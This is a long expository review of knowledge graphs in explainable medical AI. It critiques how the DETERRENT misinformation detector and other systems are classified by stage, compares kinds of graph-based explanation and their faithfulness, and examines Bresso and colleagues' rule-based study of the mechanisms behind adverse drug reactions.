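Here m₊ and m₋ are scores for how well the two entities in each triple match, and s is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The error is small when the positive triple scores well above the negative one. For example, the graph records that the drug Actonel does not heal hypocalcaemia, or low blood calcium. A network might predict that it does, because Actonel and another drug, calcitriol, both treat calcium deficiency, and calcitriol also helps with hypocalcaemia. Training with the triple error makes this prediction less likely.

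DETERRENT is therefore an in-model system by the review's own definition. *Combating Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2022), a survey of the field, supports this reading because it also describes a network that aggregates information from the combined graph to make its prediction.

The accuracy figures also suggest that the detector relies on the graph. Cui and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of misinformation that the system caught. When they made the network ignore the relations between medical entities, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.76 on articles about diabetes and from 0.93 to 0.77 on articles about cancer. Without the graph, the results were so poor that Cui and colleagues left them out of the paper. If they had used the graph only to explain a finished detector, removing it could not have made the detector less accurate.

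In some sense the explanation still comes afterwards, because a person can pick out the triples with the highest attention weights only once the network has judged an article. Cui and colleagues show this for an article suggesting that chaste tree berry might help cure diabetes, which the network identified as misinformation. The triples they present as the explanation include "insulin does not heal diabetes" and "pancreatic islet reduces risk for diabetes".

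A doctor might not be satisfied, because none of the four triples shown for the article mentions chaste tree berry. Another example in the paper includes the triple "metformin heals diabetes". Metformin treats diabetes but doesn't cure it, so "heals" evidently has several meanings in this graph.

There is also little evidence that the explanation is faithful. Apart from this one case, Cui and colleagues report average attention weights, which were higher for negative relations in misinformation and for positive relations in factual articles. The drop in F1 shows that the relations mattered to the network's overall accuracy, but to find out whether the insulin triple mattered to this verdict, they would have had to delete it and run the network again.

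Differences in writing style between sources may also have helped the network tell factual articles from misinformation, much as the copyright tag helped the horse classifier. The factual articles came from seven reliable outlets, such as Healthline and the Mayo Clinic, while the misinformation came from the fact-checking site Snopes and a tool called Hoaxy.

### Other doubtful labels

Besides DETERRENT, the review probably also misplaces KERP, a system that writes reports on medical images, by listing it as a post-model example. According to *Knowledge-driven Encode, Retrieve, Paraphrase for Medical Image Report Generation* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2019), KERP converts the image into a graph of abnormalities, retrieves suitable text templates and rewrites them for the case at hand. The graph is a layer inside the network that produces the report, which suggests an in-model label.

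A third post-model study, by Xie and colleagues, assigns medical codes to patients' health records. Rajabi and Etminani say it uses a graph neural network to capture the hierarchy among the codes and transfer knowledge between them, because some codes have few examples. This also sounds like part of a model. Rajabi and Etminani describe a study by Silva and colleagues in almost the same way, and call that one in-model. But Silva's papers in the reference list are about textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), so the description probably belongs only to Xie's study.

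The review correctly labels some other studies as post-model. In one of them, *Uncovering Semantic Bias in Neural Network Models Using a Knowledge Graph*, Nikolov and D'Aquin examined neural networks already trained to process text and left them unchanged. Ordinary post-hoc methods score the parts of one input at a time, and they considered these scores insufficient to show a model's systematic preferences across many inputs. They combined such methods with a search for rules in a knowledge graph. For instance, if the scores highlighted "Paris" in one text and "Lyon" in another, a graph that lists both as French cities could reveal a preference that neither text shows alone.

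Moving DETERRENT, KERP and Xie's system would raise the in-model count from nine to 12 and lower the post-model count from eight to five. Pre-model would still be the largest group, with 24 studies, but some of those labels are doubtful too. If a model uses a graph to make its predictions, there is a good case for calling the graph part of the model. In one pre-model study, researchers built a graph from medical records, and a neural network used the information in it to make diagnoses. In another, a graph helped an image classifier recognise classes absent from its training images.

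I suspect the pre-model category would be the largest in almost any count of this kind, because developers who want a model to learn from a graph must prepare it before training. A study that describes this preparation can qualify as pre-model regardless of how the graph is used later.

### Where the graph enters and when the explanation appears

The stage of a graph-based system is easier to judge if we ask separately when the graph enters the system and when somebody gets an explanation. *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Rajabi and Kafaie, 2022) describes several systems in which these happen at different stages.

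In one of the studies, Wang and colleagues searched for unknown side effects of cancer drugs. They built a graph of tumours, biomarkers, drugs and adverse reactions from medical literature. They calculated the correlation between each pair of entities from how often the two occurred together, and linked pairs whose correlation passed a threshold. A program then searched for every path between a drug and a reaction, and the paths served as explanations for the discoveries.

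Rajabi and Etminani call this study pre-model because the researchers built a graph from text. But the explanation comes at the end, with the discovery, and the graph appears to make the predictions itself. The links are also weaker evidence than "inhibits" in the warfarin example, which describes a mechanism. A link based on correlation shows only that two things tend to appear together in the literature.

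The two questions are easier to separate in GNN-SubNet, which looks for groups of proteins involved in a disease. It uses a graph from the start, but the explanation is produced after training. Each patient is represented as a network of interacting proteins, with molecular data such as gene activity attached to each protein, and a graph neural network classifies the patients. A separate post-hoc method then scores how important each protein was to the classification, and GNN-SubNet uses these scores to rate the links between proteins.

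| System | When the graph enters | When the explanation appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's search for side effects | at the start, as the thing the program searches | with each discovery, as a path |
| DETERRENT | in the network and its training | after each verdict, from attention weights |
| GNN-SubNet | in the network's input | after training, from a separate method |
| Nikolov and D'Aquin's rules | after training | after training |

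The two questions have the same answer only for the last system. The study of why drugs cause side effects, which the review also calls pre-model, is another mixed case. It takes features from a graph before training, but people read its explanations from the decision trees and rules that training produces.

A pharmacist would want to know when the graph enters, because that affects whether the model could have used its facts at all. They would also want to know when the explanation appears and what produces it, since these affect how directly it reflects the model's computation. DETERRENT's network had access to the triples when it made its prediction. Nikolov and D'Aquin's networks had no access to the graph behind the rules, though they may have learned similar patterns from text. The count of 24, nine and eight covers only when the graph enters, and only roughly. It doesn't show how many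 of the 40 systems would give a doctor a reason for an individual decision.

### Later uses of the scheme

Rajabi and Kafaie published their healthcare review a few days after the larger one, and Enayat Rajabi is an author of both. They say in the abstract that they will discuss pre-model, in-model and post-model uses, but they organise the body by application, with categories such as drug repurposing, adverse drug reactions and misinformation. They give no count by stage. They describe DETERRENT's attention weights, its prediction layer and how information propagates through the graph. Their description agrees with the original paper, and they do not call the system post-model.

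Rajabi and Kafaie are also more cautious about the graphs themselves. Programs that extract triples from medical text can introduce wrong names and invalid relations, and they think a graph's quality is still hard to estimate. The quality of an explanation depends largely on the precision of the graph behind it. They suggest that doctors and other experts could review a graph, and developers could then use it again to improve the model.

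*Knowledge Graphs for the Life Sciences* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats that kind of review as an example of post-model use. Experts revise the graph, and developers use the new version in the next iteration. This is nearly the opposite of the 2022 definition, under which a post-model method leaves the model unchanged and gives insight into what it has learned. Revising a graph may be useful, but it doesn't explain the current model, and for the next model it is data preparation. Readers could easily assume that "post-model" means the same thing in both surveys.

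As an example of in-model use, Chen and colleagues give SapBERT, a language model further trained on synonyms from a large medical vocabulary. They suggest that such training could improve post-model explanations, because the features the model learns would align with the graph. They also write that the benefit of a graph depends greatly on where developers use it. That is plausible, but neither of the 2022 reviews compared the quality of explanations between stages.

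No later review appears to have repeated the count. The journal assigned the original review to a 2024 issue, so some bibliographies list it as Rajabi and Etminani (2024), and its figures can look more recent than they are. Its newest studies date from 2021, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use.

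## The kinds of explanation a knowledge graph can supply

A single knowledge graph can supply several kinds of explanation, including paths, rules and sets of triples, and each answers a different question. The stage at which the graph enters a system does not determine which kind a user, such as a pharmacist, will see. All of them share some weaknesses, since the graph may be wrong or incomplete, and even a correct explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output.

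### Seven kinds of explanation from one graph

The warfarin graph, with a few more triples of the same sort, is enough to illustrate the main kinds:

| Kind | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readable feature | "The other drug inhibits an enzyme that breaks down warfarin" has a weight of 0.4 | What raised the risk score? |
| Path | fluconazole → inhibits → CYP2C9 → metabolises → warfarin | How are these two drugs connected? |
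| Rule | if one drug inhibits an enzyme that metabolises another, expect the second drug's level to rise | Which other pairs does this apply to? |
| Generalisation | "an anticoagulant" instead of "warfarin" | What sort of case is this? |
| Contrast | fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, and the other antifungal does not | Why this drug and not that one? |
| Supporting facts | fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9; fluconazole inhibits CYP3A4; warfarin is an anticoagulant | What evidence is there for the warning? |
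| Shared vocabulary | "bleeding" includes nosebleeds and bruising | What do the words in the warning mean? |

A readable feature is an input that a program computes from the graph before the model sees it:

f(a, b) = 1 if there is an enzyme e such that a inhibits e and e metabolises b, and 0 otherwise

With this feature, a model can treat fluconazole and amiodarone the same way even if few patients in the records took amiodarone. A weight on the feature also means more to a pharmacist than a weight on the word "fluconazole". But the feature leaves out the strength of the effect, because f is 1 for both weak and strong inhibitors.

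Replacing the drug and enzyme names in a path with variables turns it into a rule:

a inhibits e, and e metabolises b ⇒ a raises the level of b

The path concerns one pair of drugs, so a pharmacist can check only whether its facts are true. The rule covers every pair that fits its left side, so she can also look for exceptions. If 200 pairs in the graph fit and clinical records show a raised level in 120 of them, the rule holds for 60% of those pairs.

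A program generalises an explanation by replacing a term with a broader one from higher in the ontology. This makes the explanation shorter but sometimes false. For example, "Fluconazole strengthens the effect of anticoagulants" is wrong for heparin, an anticoagulant that CYP2C9 does not clear.

*On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, by Confalonieri and Guizzardi, illustrates generalisation with a model that predicts heart attacks. A doctor reads that the risk is 89%, with asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping peak segment (a feature of the heart's electrical trace) among the reasons. For the patient, the program replaces 89% with "high" and the two findings with "high blood pressure", because the example's small ontology defines high blood pressure as their combination. The idea is sensible, but doctors diagnose high blood pressure by measuring it, so the simpler explanation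 could mention a condition that nobody had tested the patient for.

Generalisation can also explain groups. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a technique by Tiddi and colleagues that searches a graph for what the members of a cluster have in common. In a cluster of flagged prescriptions, it might find that each contains a CYP2C9 inhibitor, even though the drug names all differ.

To produce a contrast, a program compares the triples about two drugs and shows those that apply to only one of them. A missing triple is ambiguous because, under the open-world assumption, a fact that is absent from a graph is unknown, not false. The other antifungal may not affect CYP2C9, or perhaps nobody has entered the triple. According to d'Amato, Mahon and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Graphs*, people who build ontologies often leave out negative knowledge, such as the fact that two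 classes cannot overlap. Contrasts are safer where a graph includes negative facts, and DETERRENT's graph did contain some, like "does not heal".

A set of supporting facts is easier to produce than a path because the facts don't have to form a chain. But the reader has to work out how they fit together, as with the triples that DETERRENT produced.

### Sorting by task, type of graph and role

Dividing this work by training stage leaves out distinctions that surveys draw, such as differences in what needs explaining. *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI* (Lecue, 2020) goes through the areas of AI one by one, using the submission categories of AAAI, a large AI conference. In computer vision, people want to know which pixels led the model to detect an object. In planning, they ask why the program chose one action over another. If a program that schedules nurses' shifts finds that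 no timetable satisfies every constraint, the useful explanation identifies which constraints to relax. Such a program may search for a timetable without any training, in which case the division by training stage does not apply.

For each area, Lecue suggests what graphs might add. For example, constraints could be entities in a graph, so that the relations between them guide the search. These are mostly proposals, and peer reviewers of the version Lecue submitted in 2019 disagreed about them. One recommended acceptance, while another recommended rejection, partly because the role of graphs was "not convincingly established or explained". A third, Guilin Qi, objected that Lecue treated a knowledge graph as merely a graph and neglected related techniques such as ontologies.

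Tiddi and Schlobach (2022), in *Knowledge graphs as tools for explainable machine learning*, sort systems by machine-learning task and by type of graph. The type of graph matters because it limits which facts an explanation can contain. DBpedia takes its facts from the information boxes in Wikipedia articles, while ConceptNet is a general linguistic graph that combines several sources. Either might help explain why a classifier labelled a picture "kitchen", but a pharmacist would probably need a specialised medical graph. A system that uses DBpedia after training and one that uses a medical graph after training would have the same stage label, though perhaps only the second would be useful to the pharmacist.

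Tiddi and Schlobach's survey also covers methods that justify a model's decision by outside reasoning, independently of how the model reached it. Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, consider this scope too broad. They limit their own survey to systems that take a graph as input, and classify these partly by how they represent the graph. Symbolic representations keep the names of entities and relations, while sub-symbolic ones, called embeddings, turn each into a list of numbers, which people cannot understand at scale. A model can therefore take a readable graph as input and convert it into a form that people cannot read.

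Confalonieri and Guizzardi sort by the role of an ontology instead, and distinguish three:

- In reference modelling, the ontology describes explanations themselves. The Explanation Ontology of Chari and colleagues has terms for the user's question and situation, the system's recommendation and the type of explanation, such as counterfactual or statistical. A hospital could use it to specify that pharmacists need contrasts.
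- In common-sense reasoning, the ontology supplies background that a statistical model lacks. If a program identifies something as an event, for instance, it can infer that it takes time and has participants.
- In knowledge refinement, the ontology makes an explanation more general or more specific, as in the heart-attack example.

The doctor and the patient in that example receive different explanations, although the model, facts and stage are the same. Sorting explanations by role, unlike sorting by stage, takes the reader into account. The roles also have different practical obstacles. In a later version of the paper, *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi say that people must agree on what reference models include, and that general explanation ontologies have so far been used mainly in academic work. For common-sense reasoning,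 the main obstacle is matching the model's data to the ontology's terms, which needs human supervision and manual adjustment.

*Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) distinguishes knowledge that researchers build into the learning process from knowledge they give to the explanation method. This distinction may be the most relevant to faithfulness, because only a graph built into the learning process can have influenced the model's answer.

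### The case for graphs

One argument for knowledge graphs is that they let a system explain its outputs in terms its users already know. Confalonieri and Guizzardi point out that every explanation relies on background knowledge, and that users who lack it must look for it elsewhere or risk drawing false conclusions. A path through the enzyme CYP2C9 gives a pharmacist some of the background she would have to supply herself if she saw only a list of weights. The system can also use an ontology to adjust the wording for a patient.

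The other argument is that a graph contains facts the training data lack. Lecue objects that existing methods use a "flat representation of data", with no context. The drug-warning model's records contain nothing about enzymes, so an analysis of how the model uses them cannot reveal the role of CYP2C9 unless somebody supplies the connection. Graphs can also help with cases that are rare or absent in training. d'Amato and colleagues describe using graphs to recognise new classes through their relations to familiar ones. For example, a new antifungal with no patient records could still have a triple, based on laboratory work, linking it to CYP2C9.

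Both arguments are good, but people sometimes overstate them. Lecue, for example, writes that graphs support causation "natively". A graph can contain a relation called "causes", but a program can't work out from that label what would happen if someone changed a drug's dose. Confalonieri and Guizzardi know of only a few attempts to define causality within an ontology.

A graph is not automatically easy to read. In *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl interviewed 13 researchers and engineers who build knowledge graphs and showed them explanations from published systems, including graph paths, tables of rules and displays of attention weights. The participants often found the explanations too complex or not informative enough, and strongly preferred natural language. Patients probably would too, since most have less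 experience with graphs.

### Errors, gaps and rival paths

The most obvious objection is that the graph may be wrong. Large graphs combine many sources, and d'Amato and colleagues say the graphs tend to be incomplete and noisy despite considerable efforts to improve them. Longer explanations are more likely to contain an error. If each triple is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, a path of n triples is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, this is about 90% for two triples and 77% for five.

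Missing facts can be harder to notice than wrong ones, because every fact in an explanation can be true even when the graph is incomplete. Suppose the triple "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" is missing. A program that looks for any connection between the two drugs may find only the route through CYP3A4. The pharmacist would receive a correct path that leaves out the more important mechanism.

A complete graph has the opposite problem, since it may offer far too many paths. If every entity has 50 links, about 125,000 three-step routes start from any one drug. Some are true of almost any pair:

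fluconazole → is a → drug ← is a ← warfarin

A ranking method would easily discard this path, but others are harder to judge. Two drugs may share a target protein, a side effect and a disease whose literature mentions both, and each connection could look like a reason for the warning. Knowing how often the same pattern occurs between harmless pairs would help. If it connects 90% of the pairs that the model flags and 85% of those it does not, it does little to explain why the model flagged this one. Showing several paths, or a set of supporting facts, avoids an arbitrary choice but gives the pharmacist more to read.

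Defenders of knowledge graphs can reply that a graph's errors are at least visible. A specialist can read, dispute and correct a false triple, whereas a neural network may store the same mistake across thousands of parameters. Being able to see the error helps most if the model used the triple, because a faithful explanation then reveals a fault in the system. If the model did not use it, the explanation is wrong about both the drugs and the model, and correcting the graph will improve only future explanations.

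Even a true triple may be unclear. Confalonieri and Guizzardi acknowledge that ontologies and graphs may themselves need explaining. Their remedy is "ontological unpacking", which means identifying what in the world makes a statement true. To unpack "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9", an author might say that the enzyme breaks down warfarin more slowly while fluconazole is in the body, and by how much at a given dose. Unpacking would also have exposed the problem with "metformin heals diabetes" in DETERRENT's graph. But it makes an explanation longer, so Confalonieri and Guizzardi recommend combining it with methods for removing detail the reader does not need.

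### Graphs built by black-box models

Many knowledge graphs are built partly by opaque models. Developers use language models to find entities and relations in text, and other models to decide that "Coumadin" and "warfarin" are the same drug or to predict missing facts. D'Amato and colleagues object that a system's reasoning over the finished graph can then be readable while the graph's construction remains opaque. In that case, a user can trace a drug warning back to a triple in the graph but can't see how a model produced that triple.

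Zhang and colleagues looked for ways to explain this construction work. Their search, in late 2022, led to 84 papers:

| Task | Papers |
|---|---|
| Predicting missing links | 53 |
| Deciding whether two records describe the same thing | 14 |
| Extracting relations | 9 |
| Extracting entities | 6 |
| Updating an ontology | 1 |
| Detecting inconsistencies | 1 |

Most of the research therefore concerns adding facts to an existing graph, and much less of it concerns how the original facts got there. We cannot tell from the review how many graphs depend on black boxes, because it included only papers that proposed some form of explanation. Of the 84 papers, 58 either did not evaluate their explanations or only discussed a few examples.

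Of the 13 participants interviewed from August to November 2023, five worked mainly by hand, five combined manual and automatic work, and three relied on automation alone. They usually put a good deal of manual work into designing ontologies but preferred automated tools for extracting and completing facts. In a graph built this way, people would have defined what "inhibits" means, but a model might have labelled fluconazole as an inhibitor.

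Six participants said that the opacity of their tools affected their work. The other seven were less concerned, some because they worked mostly by hand and two because they cared only about the quality of the resulting graph. Twelve of the 13 said they knew where their data came from, but one participant did not know how the benchmark datasets had been created, and another could not tell where data from external services originated.

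Twelve participants also checked results by hand, usually by inspecting a sample. This is a useful safeguard, but one participant said the main difficulty was choosing a relevant sample. A random one could easily miss the single false triple behind a dangerous explanation. The study is small, and Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through events and specialist mailing lists, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and automation is probably more common now.

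The objection about opaque construction is weaker when people can check a graph's facts against their sources. A pharmacist can check "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" against the drug's label without understanding the program that extracted it, but she needs a record of the triple's source, called its provenance. Nine of the 13 participants tracked provenance, and one wanted a standard record attached to the finished graph. The objection is much stronger for facts that a model predicted, because there may be no source sentence to consult. A graph that mixes extracted and predicted triples should therefore label them, so that the pharmacist knows which ones she can look up.

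### Whether the model used the facts

Suppose now that the graph is correct, complete and well documented. d'Amato and colleagues argue that many explanations would still fail, because the method that produces them uses only the model's output and the graph:

explanation = g(output, graph)

Any two models with the same output then receive the same explanation. d'Amato and colleagues imagine two image classifiers that assign the same label, one because it learned relevant features and the other because it memorised the test images. Their explanations should differ, but they cannot. The model that flags nearly every warfarin prescription would likewise receive the same CYP2C9 path as a better model.

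They conclude that a graph must be part of the model to help much with explanation, but they are cautious about this approach too. Attention weights can show which paths a network focused on, but not why, and a network that exchanges information with a graph during training may be very hard to follow. In 2023 they knew of no graph-based method that demonstrably improved interpretability, and they left open whether a generally applicable one was possible.

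Their argument is decisive against methods of the form above, but it does not cover every method used after training. Nikolov and D'Aquin's rules depended on feature attributions as well as the graph, so two networks that reacted to different words could receive different rules. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe another approach, in which researchers train a small network for each concept in an ontology. Each network uses the original model's activations to estimate whether its concept is relevant to the case at hand. Two models with the same output but different activations could therefore receive different explanations. The approach is inefficient for large models, and finding a concept in the activations does not prove that the model used it, but researchers can at least investigate whether it did.

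The pharmacist may want to know whether fluconazole and warfarin are dangerous together, rather than why the model warned her. The CYP2C9 path is then good evidence, however the model arrived at its warning. Schramm and colleagues exclude such justifications from their survey, but they can be valuable if the screen presents them as pharmacology and not as the model's reasoning. They are informative only if the program can also report that it found no plausible mechanism, which would give the pharmacist a reason to doubt a false alarm about warfarin and a harmless drug. A program that always returns its best path will make that alarm look justified.

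## Before training: finding why drugs cause side effects

One way to be sure that a model relied on facts from a knowledge graph is to give it no other information and choose a type of model that people can read. Bresso, Monnin and colleagues (2021) did both in *Investigating ADR mechanisms with Explainable AI*, a study of adverse drug reactions (ADRs), the harmful side effects of medicines. Drug trials and later monitoring show how often a reaction occurs, but usually not how the drug causes it. Bresso and colleagues hoped that the facts their model used to recognise harmful drugs would also suggest how those drugs cause the reactions. That depends on whether the facts are related to the harm, which is much harder to establish than whether the model used them.

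### The graph and the lists of drugs

The graph, PGxLOD, covers pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect responses to drugs. It combines six databases and contains about 88 million triples, with 63,485 drugs and nearly 495,000 genetic factors. Bresso and colleagues studied liver injury and severe skin reactions because experts had already sorted hundreds of drugs by their risk of causing each.

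| | Liver injury | Severe skin reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert list | DILIrank, 1,036 drugs | RegiSCAR list, 874 drugs |
| Classes treated as harmful | most concern | very probable, probable, possible |
| Classes treated as harmless | no concern | unlikely, very unlikely |
| Harmful drugs used | 146 | 102 |
| Harmless drugs used | 224 | 290 |

The totals are smaller than the original lists partly because Bresso and colleagues could use only drugs they had matched to the graph. They also left out the 532 drugs in DILIrank's two middle classes, so the liver results apply to the clearer cases. The skin labels are less certain. Only 37 drugs on the whole RegiSCAR list are "probable" or "very probable" causes, so at least 65 of the 102 harmful drugs are "possible" ones. When the model's prediction differs from a "possible" label, the label may be wrong.

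### Turning the graph into a table

A decision tree needs a table with one row per drug and one column per feature. To build it, Bresso and colleagues first merged duplicate entries, since the same drug could appear once from each database. A program then started at each drug and followed the links outwards, collecting three kinds of feature:

- A neighbour is any entity the program can reach from the drug within a set number of steps.
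- A path is a chain of triples, here one that starts at the drug.
- A path pattern is a path in which broader classes from an ontology replace some of the entities.

We can make one of each by hand from a few triples about warfarin. Suppose the graph records that fluconazole and amiodarone inhibit CYP2C9, that the antibiotic clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, and that both enzymes metabolise warfarin. The ontology classifies CYP2C9 and CYP3A4 as enzymes and warfarin as an anticoagulant.

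| Drug | Neighbour: CYP2C9 | Path: inhibits → CYP2C9 → metabolises → warfarin | Pattern: inhibits → enzyme → metabolises → anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| fluconazole | true | true | true |
| amiodarone | true | true | true |
| clarithromycin | false | false | true |
| warfarin | false | false | false |

The pattern captures something the three inhibitors share, even though they act on different enzymes. Warfarin has no features here because the program follows links only in the direction they point, and these links all point towards warfarin.

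A feature's support is the number of drugs that have it, which is two for the path and three for the pattern. *Tackling scalability issues in mining path patterns from knowledge graphs* (Monnin, Couceiro and colleagues, 2020) explains how support keeps the search manageable. Adding a step to a path can never increase its support, so once a path has too few drugs, the program can ignore every longer path that begins with it. This matters because a single two-step path in the paper's small example can produce up to 11 patterns.

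Bresso and colleagues required a support of at least five. Their program also stopped at entities with more than 500 links, because these lead almost everywhere. If a path and a more general pattern applied to the same drugs, the program kept only the path. It ignored the graph's direct links between drugs and side effects, which would have revealed the answer. It kept only features that mentioned a gene, a biological pathway or a similar term, because experts had said that such features might explain a reaction.

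| Filters for liver injury | Neighbours | Paths and patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,488,531 | not computed |
| Stop at entities with over 500 links | 2,419,957 | not computed |
| Also limit paths to three steps and require five drugs | 175,652 | 20,145,635 |
| Also require a relevant biological term | 4,069 | 102,674 |

The final table still had almost 290 features for every drug, so some will fit the labels by luck. If each of 10,000 features belonged to five of the 370 drugs chosen at random, about 90 would belong only to drugs that harm the liver.

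### Training the trees and rules

To narrow down the features, Bresso and colleagues trained up to ten small decision trees in sequence, each focused on the drugs that earlier trees had misclassified. They kept every feature that appeared in at least one tree and trained a final tree on those. They repeated this procedure ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the drugs for testing. They also trained a rule learner called JRip, which produces a short list of if-then rules.

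| Accuracy | Liver injury | Severe skin reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "harmless" | 61% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 81% |
| Rule learner | 72% | 71% |

The first row gives the accuracy of always answering "harmless", calculated from the numbers of harmful and harmless drugs. The skin results are less impressive beside it, since the tree is only seven percentage points more accurate and the rule learner is slightly less accurate. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, though, because the researchers weighted the drugs during training so that the smaller, harmful group counted as much as the harmless one. The tree found about two thirds of the harmful drugs for each reaction, while always answering "harmless" finds none.

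When Bresso and colleagues shuffled the labels, the tree ranked harmful drugs above harmless ones no better than chance. The features therefore contain information about the experts' labels.

In another, less reassuring check, the researchers replaced the experts' harmless drugs with drugs drawn at random from the graph, and accuracy rose to between 92% and 94%. They concluded that the experts' harmless drugs are probably similar to the harmful ones, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. The random drugs may also have been less well studied and had fewer links, in which case the model may partly have learned to recognise well-studied drugs.

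They made five such random draws for each reaction. For liver injury, the procedure selected about 122 features each time, but only six appeared in all five runs, even though the harmful drugs were always the same. Some of this instability may be harmless, since features that apply to nearly the same drugs can replace each other in a tree. But a researcher looking for the cause of liver injury would get a rather different list of candidate causes from each run.

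### What the experts were asked

For the expert review, Bresso and colleagues trained JRip on all the drugs, which produced six rules for liver injury and five for skin reactions. One liver rule classes a drug as harmful if the graph links it to the enzyme CYP3A4 but has no chain from the drug through a pathway and a compound to another enzyme, CYP2A6. The second condition is hard to interpret because a chain missing from the graph may still exist in the body.

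Excluding features too general to interpret, the rules contained 11 distinct features for liver injury and 13 for skin reactions. Three experts in pharmacy and pharmacology judged separately whether each feature might explain the reaction, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". They could spend up to 15 minutes checking the literature.

| Experts' answers | Liver injury (11 features) | Skin reactions (13 features) |
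|---|---|---|
| At least one "yes" or "maybe" | 11 | 13 |
| At least two "yes" or "maybe" | 10 | 10 |
| Three "yes" or "maybe" | 8 | 5 |
| Three "yes" | 2 | 1 |

According to the abstract, the experts fully agreed that 73% of the liver features and 38% of the skin features were "possibly explanatory". Those figures come from the third row, where a "maybe" counts as agreement. Only three of the 24 features got a "yes" from every expert.

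Those three features mostly indicate that the method can recover known biology. One describes drugs that interact with an enzyme found in the endoplasmic reticulum, a cell structure that in the liver holds many of the enzymes that break down drugs. Another is the enzyme CYP2B6. Earlier research had already linked variants of its gene to severe skin reactions. Bresso and colleagues accept that such features may add nothing new, and consider finding them the least the method should do. A more novel candidate, a link to electron transport, received one "yes", one "maybe" and one "no" for skin reactions, and the researchers found no study connecting it with skin toxicity.

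The ratings are also hard to interpret because the experts did not rate any randomly chosen features for comparison. A random gene or pathway might also have earned a fair number of "maybes". The filters had already removed the kinds of features least likely to seem relevant. When a rule required a feature to be absent, the researchers counted the feature as explanatory if an expert thought either its presence or its absence could explain the reaction. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. The researchers present the study as a small feasibility test, and I would treat the 73% as evidence that the features are worth a pharmacologist's time, not that they cause the reactions.

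### Predicting a reaction without causing it

A feature can predict a reaction very well without causing it. For example, several tuberculosis drugs harm the liver, so "acts on a bacterial protein" might help a model recognise harmful drugs. But the damage may come from what the liver turns those drugs into, not from their effect on bacteria. An expert might reject this feature, but a human enzyme with the same purely statistical connection would look much more convincing. To find out whether the enzyme was a cause, researchers would need something like a laboratory experiment that blocks it and measures whether the drug still damages liver cells.

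*Exploring common mechanisms of adverse drug reactions and disease phenotypes* (Firoozbakht, Elkjaer and colleagues, 2025) describes DREAMER, a system meant to reduce this problem. For each reaction, DREAMER starts from the proteins that the responsible drugs target and spreads a score through a network of interacting proteins. It does the same from proteins linked to diseases with the same symptom, then keeps the proteins that stand out in both searches. If drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm and inherited rhythm disorders both lead to the same ion channel, the evidence for that channel is stronger than it would be from the drugs alone.

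Of 649 reactions, 120 had a significant overlap between the two sets of proteins. But the drugs behind a reaction often treat similar illnesses, so a protein may appear because of the illness and not the side effect. Firoozbakht and colleagues therefore removed drugs that treat the organ the reaction affects, and proteins associated with the drugs' intended uses. After this, 67 of the 120 reactions still had a significant overlap. Some of the other 53 may have been real findings that were too weak to detect with fewer drugs, but the drop shows how much a drug's purpose can influence the results. Bresso and colleagues do not describe a similar control, so some of their features may reflect what the drugs treat.

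### A pre-model graph and a readable model

Rajabi and Etminani's pre-model label fits the graph, but the explanation comes from rules learned in training. By itself, the feature table lists over 100,000 drug properties without showing which ones matter for liver injury.

Both the inputs and the model have to be readable. *Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system that also uses true-or-false features that record a drug's known metabolic roles, but adds them to a neural network's numerical representation of the molecule. The network remains unreadable even though those features are readable.

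*Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a review of medical knowledge graphs, covers a system with the opposite problem, a readable model with unreadable inputs. The system's developers trained a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, on the differences between embeddings of drugs and side effects.

In Bresso and colleagues' system, the rules are the classifier, so they explain its decisions faithfully and most of the dispute over pre-model explanation does not apply. However, the experts assessed the features as explanations of liver injury and skin reactions, and the rules can be wrong about what causes these side effects.

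### Comparison with learned representations

Bresso and colleagues expected neural networks that learn their own representations of the graph to be more accurate, but did not test any. Later work suggests that readable paths can compete with embeddings, but has not shown that simple trees and rules can.

Embeddings do not always help. Myklebust, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adverse Biological Effect Predictions Using Knowledge Graphs*, used them to predict the concentration at which a chemical kills an organism. The embeddings improved predictions for species the model had not seen, but added noise for unseen chemicals, where the model did worse than always predicting the average would have. This weakness is relevant to new drugs, which are also unseen chemicals, although the study concerned environmental toxicity.

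Ni, Min and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in favour of paths in *KRDQN*. They trained a neural network to search for routes from a drug through its target, a pathway and a gene to a side effect, and rewarded it for following biologically sensible examples. It ranked true drug–reaction pairs above false ones 83% of the time, better than the embedding methods they tested, though its lead on some other measures was small. The 83% figure isn't comparable with Bresso and colleagues' results because the task and data were different. The system is also less transparent than Bresso and colleagues' approach, because a person can read the path but not the network that chose it.

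The evidence for KRDQN's explanations is weaker than the evidence for its predictions. Ni and colleagues checked whether similar drugs received similar paths for 468 reactions. They found a significant positive relationship for 175 reactions (37%) and a significant negative one for 60. The 74.5% they report as positive counts only these statistically significant cases. They also compared the paths for two drugs with the medical literature, but did not have independent experts rate them. Precision fell from 73% for the most common reactions to 50% for the rarest, which Ni and colleagues note are often the most severe.

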